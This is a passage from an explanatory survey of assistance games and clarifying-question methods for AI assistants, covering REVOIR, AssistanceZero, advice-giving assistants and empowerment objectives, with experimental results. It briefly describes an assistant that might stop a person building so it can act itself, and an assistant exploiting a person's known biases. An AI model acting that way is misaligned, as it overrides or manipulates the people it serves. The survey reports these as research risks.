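*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, which also works when the person isn't perfectly rational. The method made larger problems solvable, and in these the simulated people again taught the robot through their actions.

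### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better an assistant can expect to do with an answer than without it. Suppose again that the right order is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, and that interrupting Alice to ask subtracts 1. At 70 percent confidence, ordering at once is worth 4. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. With confidence p, ordering is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This exceeds 9 when p is above 0.95, and the assistant should then order without asking.

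In general, it should ask when its confidence is below

1 − cost of asking / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

| Situation | Cost of asking | Wrong order | Ask below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 1 | −10 | 95% |
| Alice is impatient | 4 | −10 | 80% |
| A mistake is serious | 1 | −100 | 99% |
| Both | 4 | −100 | 96% |

A mistake might be serious if one of the dishes contained something Alice is allergic to. Ordering at 90 percent confidence would then be worth 9 − 10 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing, so the assistant should wait if it can't reach her.

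Waiting can also be better than asking. If Alice is about to open the menu herself, the assistant will soon learn what she wants without interrupting her, and the only drawback is a short delay.

A question is useful only if an answer could change what the assistant does. Asking whether Alice prefers lentil or tomato soup would reduce the assistant's uncertainty about her tastes, but wouldn't help it order from a restaurant that serves neither. So an assistant that asks until it is sure of everything will ask too many questions. In Drift-Bench++, asking improved the results, but each question used up some of the customer's patience.

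The calculation can go wrong if the assistant misunderstands the person. If Alice's answers are right only 80 percent of the time, perhaps because she isn't paying attention, asking is worth 8 − 2 − 1 = 5. At 75 percent it is worth 4, the same as ordering at once, and below that ordering at once is better. The assistant may also be overconfident. If it is 96 percent confident when it should be 70 percent confident, it will order without asking, expecting 9.2 but getting 4 on average.

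*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested a related mistake with simulated people who were still discovering which options they liked, as Alice might be in her first weeks of eating salad. Assistance helped most kinds of learner when the assistant had the right model of them. But an assistant that assumed they already knew what they liked and just made occasional errors could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

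Some questions are worth asking even when the user isn't ordering anything. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in relationships. Alice's assistant could ask once a month whether she still wants it to refuse burgers, which would be less annoying than asking every evening.

### Simulating answers before asking

An assistant that talks to people can't list every possible question and answer in advance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to estimate the value of a question. Its system, REVOIR, needs no additional training.

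For example, a user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Like GOOD, REVOIR has a language model propose possible intents, in this case five, and score how well each fits the conversation. It then scales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.

REVOIR then drafts five questions. For each one, it imagines a user with each of the five intents and simulates that user's reply. It updates its probabilities after each simulated reply, drafts an answer and estimates how good the answer would be. Averaging over the replies gives:

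value of asking = expected value of answering after the reply − cost of the question − cost of the reply

The assistant asks its best question if asking has a higher value than answering at once. The user sets the number of words they are willing to read and write per message, and a length penalty rises from zero once a message exceeds that number.

When the user can correct a poor answer, REVOIR also counts the benefit of the correction. Suppose Alice can swap a wrong dish before the kitchen starts cooking, but having to swap reduces the value of getting the right dish from 10 to 8. If the assistant is 70 percent confident in its choice, ordering at once is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, more than the 9 for asking.

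The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. One language model played the user, and another graded the final answers out of 100. The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It counts both the assistant's questions and the user's corrections as clarifications.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Clarifications, if the user can correct it | Score |
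|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 55.0 | 3.6 | 56.9 |
| Asks to reduce uncertainty, weighing the cost | 8.2 | 52.9 | 9.3 | 55.6 |
| Asks until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 52.2 | 11.9 | 54.1 |
| Model reasons and decides for itself | 3.8 | 54.1 | 5.1 | 56.8 |
| Never asks | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |

The differences in score are small. REVOIR's clearest advantage is that it needed fewer clarifications than the other methods that asked when the user could correct it. When answers were final, a model that reasoned 20 times and took a majority vote scored 56.4, slightly higher than REVOIR, but it processed more than three times as much text.

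In a second, harder test, an assistant had to cook in a simulated home while respecting preferences the user hadn't mentioned, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked, which suggests that asking more doesn't help if the assistant uses the answers poorly.

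Reasoning for longer did not work as well as weighing up the questions. With more reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the interactive methods, because it listed several possible answers. When asked about Santa, it named the actors from four versions of the film. The grading didn't penalise length, so it rewarded this strategy more than an impatient reader might. Still, a short list can be more helpful than a question when the assistant is only giving information. It is less useful when the assistant is acting, for example by ordering dinner, because the person usually wants only one of the options.

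REVOIR still did well when the simulated user sometimes replied with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess". In a small check, human judges and the simulated user agreed on whether an answer would satisfy the user in 72 of 89 conversations. But the human judges would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated user did in REVOIR's tests. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one.

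### Building a house without seeing the plan

The systems so far mainly decide what to say. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant that helps through its actions. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building area has 1,100 positions, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

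An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it more active, but an assistant trained this way might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does, and learns to choose the ones with the best results. It can therefore help with tasks that depend little on the details of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, and leave the decorations until the plan is clearer.

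The researchers also needed a realistic simulated person to train the assistant with. Simulated people who planned almost perfectly built much faster than real people, finishing about 80 percent of the house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent. The simulated person that worked best for training combined some planning with imitation of five real people the researchers had recorded building.

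With this partner, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's work from 245 actions to 179. Another assistant was trained to imitate a human helper, much as developers first train chatbots on examples of good answers. It built only 3 percent of the house and saved the person about four actions.

The researchers then had real players build the same house alone and with three different helpers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

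These players had a fixed plan in front of them and no reason to depart from it. Alice has no such plan for her diet, and removing a burger from her basket doesn't show whether she has changed her mind or is resisting temptation. The experiment therefore shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, but only when the person has a clear goal that stays the same.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preference can change every round. After each round, the assistant sees both sides' actions and the reward, but not the preference, so it can't tell how well another action would have done. The paper proves fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help in some versions of this game.

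*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) considers the effort of judging an assistant's proposals. Alice can assess "salad or soup?" at a glance, but a weekly meal plan might take her ten minutes. An assistant that counts only the number of proposals would treat the two as equally demanding.

### Advice when both goals and biases are unknown

An assistant can also handle uncertainty by suggesting an action and leaving the decision to the person. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) designed an assistant that starts without knowing a person's goals or biases and, at each step, suggests an action for the person to consider.

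In their model, the person first picks the best action they can think of, using the Boltzmann formula. They then compare it with the suggestion and switch with probability

P(switch) = exp(β × gain) / (1 + exp(β × gain))

The gain is how much better the suggestion seems to the person. With β = 1, Alice would accept a suggested dish 88 percent of the time if it seemed 2 units better than her own choice, but only 12 percent of the time if it seemed 2 units worse. A bad suggestion would therefore usually do little harm, whereas an assistant that ordered for her would impose every mistake.

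A person's reactions to advice are evidence about both her goals and her biases. Advice that everyone would accept reveals little about either, so it is sometimes better for the assistant to suggest something that people with different goals or biases would react to differently.

One experiment simulated people planning a day trip from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that didn't know about the bias might conclude that they disliked museums when the museums were too far away. After 18 interactions, people whose assistant advised them had better plans than people whose assistant learned their preferences and took over. Advisers that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, were less helpful than the one that inferred whether each person had it.

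In a second experiment, simulated shopkeepers decided how much to produce, but were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. They scored 124 on average without help, 166 with the best assistant that learned their goals and then took over, and 186 with advice. An automatic system that knew their true goals scored 188.

The assistant could infer biases because De Peuter and Kaski had told it which kinds were possible. This is consistent with the proof that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes. They also tested the assistant only on simulated people who made decisions in the way it expected.

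Advice is safe only if people tend to reject bad suggestions. Someone who always accepts the top suggestion has little more protection than someone whose assistant orders for them. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit them. For example, an assistant that knew Alice never scrolled past the third dish could list healthy dishes first, but a restaurant could use the same knowledge to sell her burgers.

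### Keeping the person's options open

Some researchers try to avoid inferring goals at all. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions affect what happens later. They measure it as:

empowerment = uncertainty about the future − uncertainty that remains once the person's action is known

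Suppose Alice has an app with four buttons and is equally likely to press each. If each button reliably brings a different dinner, her choice removes two bits of uncertainty about which dinner will arrive, enough to distinguish four possibilities. If all four bring salad, her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is zero. An assistant could increase her empowerment by repairing the buttons, without knowing which one she wants to press.

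Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals are not spread this way. Alice, for example, cares much more about what she eats than about the colour of the napkin.

The empowerment method was tested with simulated people in a grid with obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 39 with one that inferred the person's reward function and 69 with one that acted at random. Reward inference did worse than random behaviour here, so the result doesn't show that empowerment would beat a good method of goal inference.

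Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. When a programmer's next few words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. They therefore trained the assistant to complete predictable code and stop when the next step became uncertain, because the programmer often has a decision to make there. An assistant for Alice might similarly fill in her address and payment details but leave the choice of dish to her.

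Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version whose suggestions had a maximum length. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the trained version more. It made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1 percent of them instead of 6.2 percent. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. But the trained version's suggestions were about half as long, which may explain part of the preference. The study also used only competitive programming puzzles.

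This approach still requires some inference, because the assistant has to predict what the programmer will type. But the assistant doesn't need to know why, and it leaves the less predictable choices to the programmer.

People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The child will limit where they can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. Alice's instruction to refuse her burgers is similar. She deliberately gave up an option, and an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to give it back.

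Empowerment can also increase in ways that serve none of a person's goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant may prefer to give someone a lot of influence over things they don't care about. For example, an app that offered Alice 64 napkin colours but always brought the same dinner would give her up to six bits of empowerment, compared with two for the app with four dinners.

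They compare this with a measure of power that estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each possible goal if they tried, then combines the results. The napkin app would score badly on this measure because Alice couldn't get most of the dinners she might want. In simulations of simple random worlds, the two kinds of measure were correlated but often gave different situations the highest score. The researchers don't claim that either would be a safe objective for an assistant.

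The second measure requires a list of goals Alice might have, but the assistant doesn't need to know which one she has. Refusing her a burger reduces her power if the list contains only dinners, but may increase it if the list also includes sticking to her diet.
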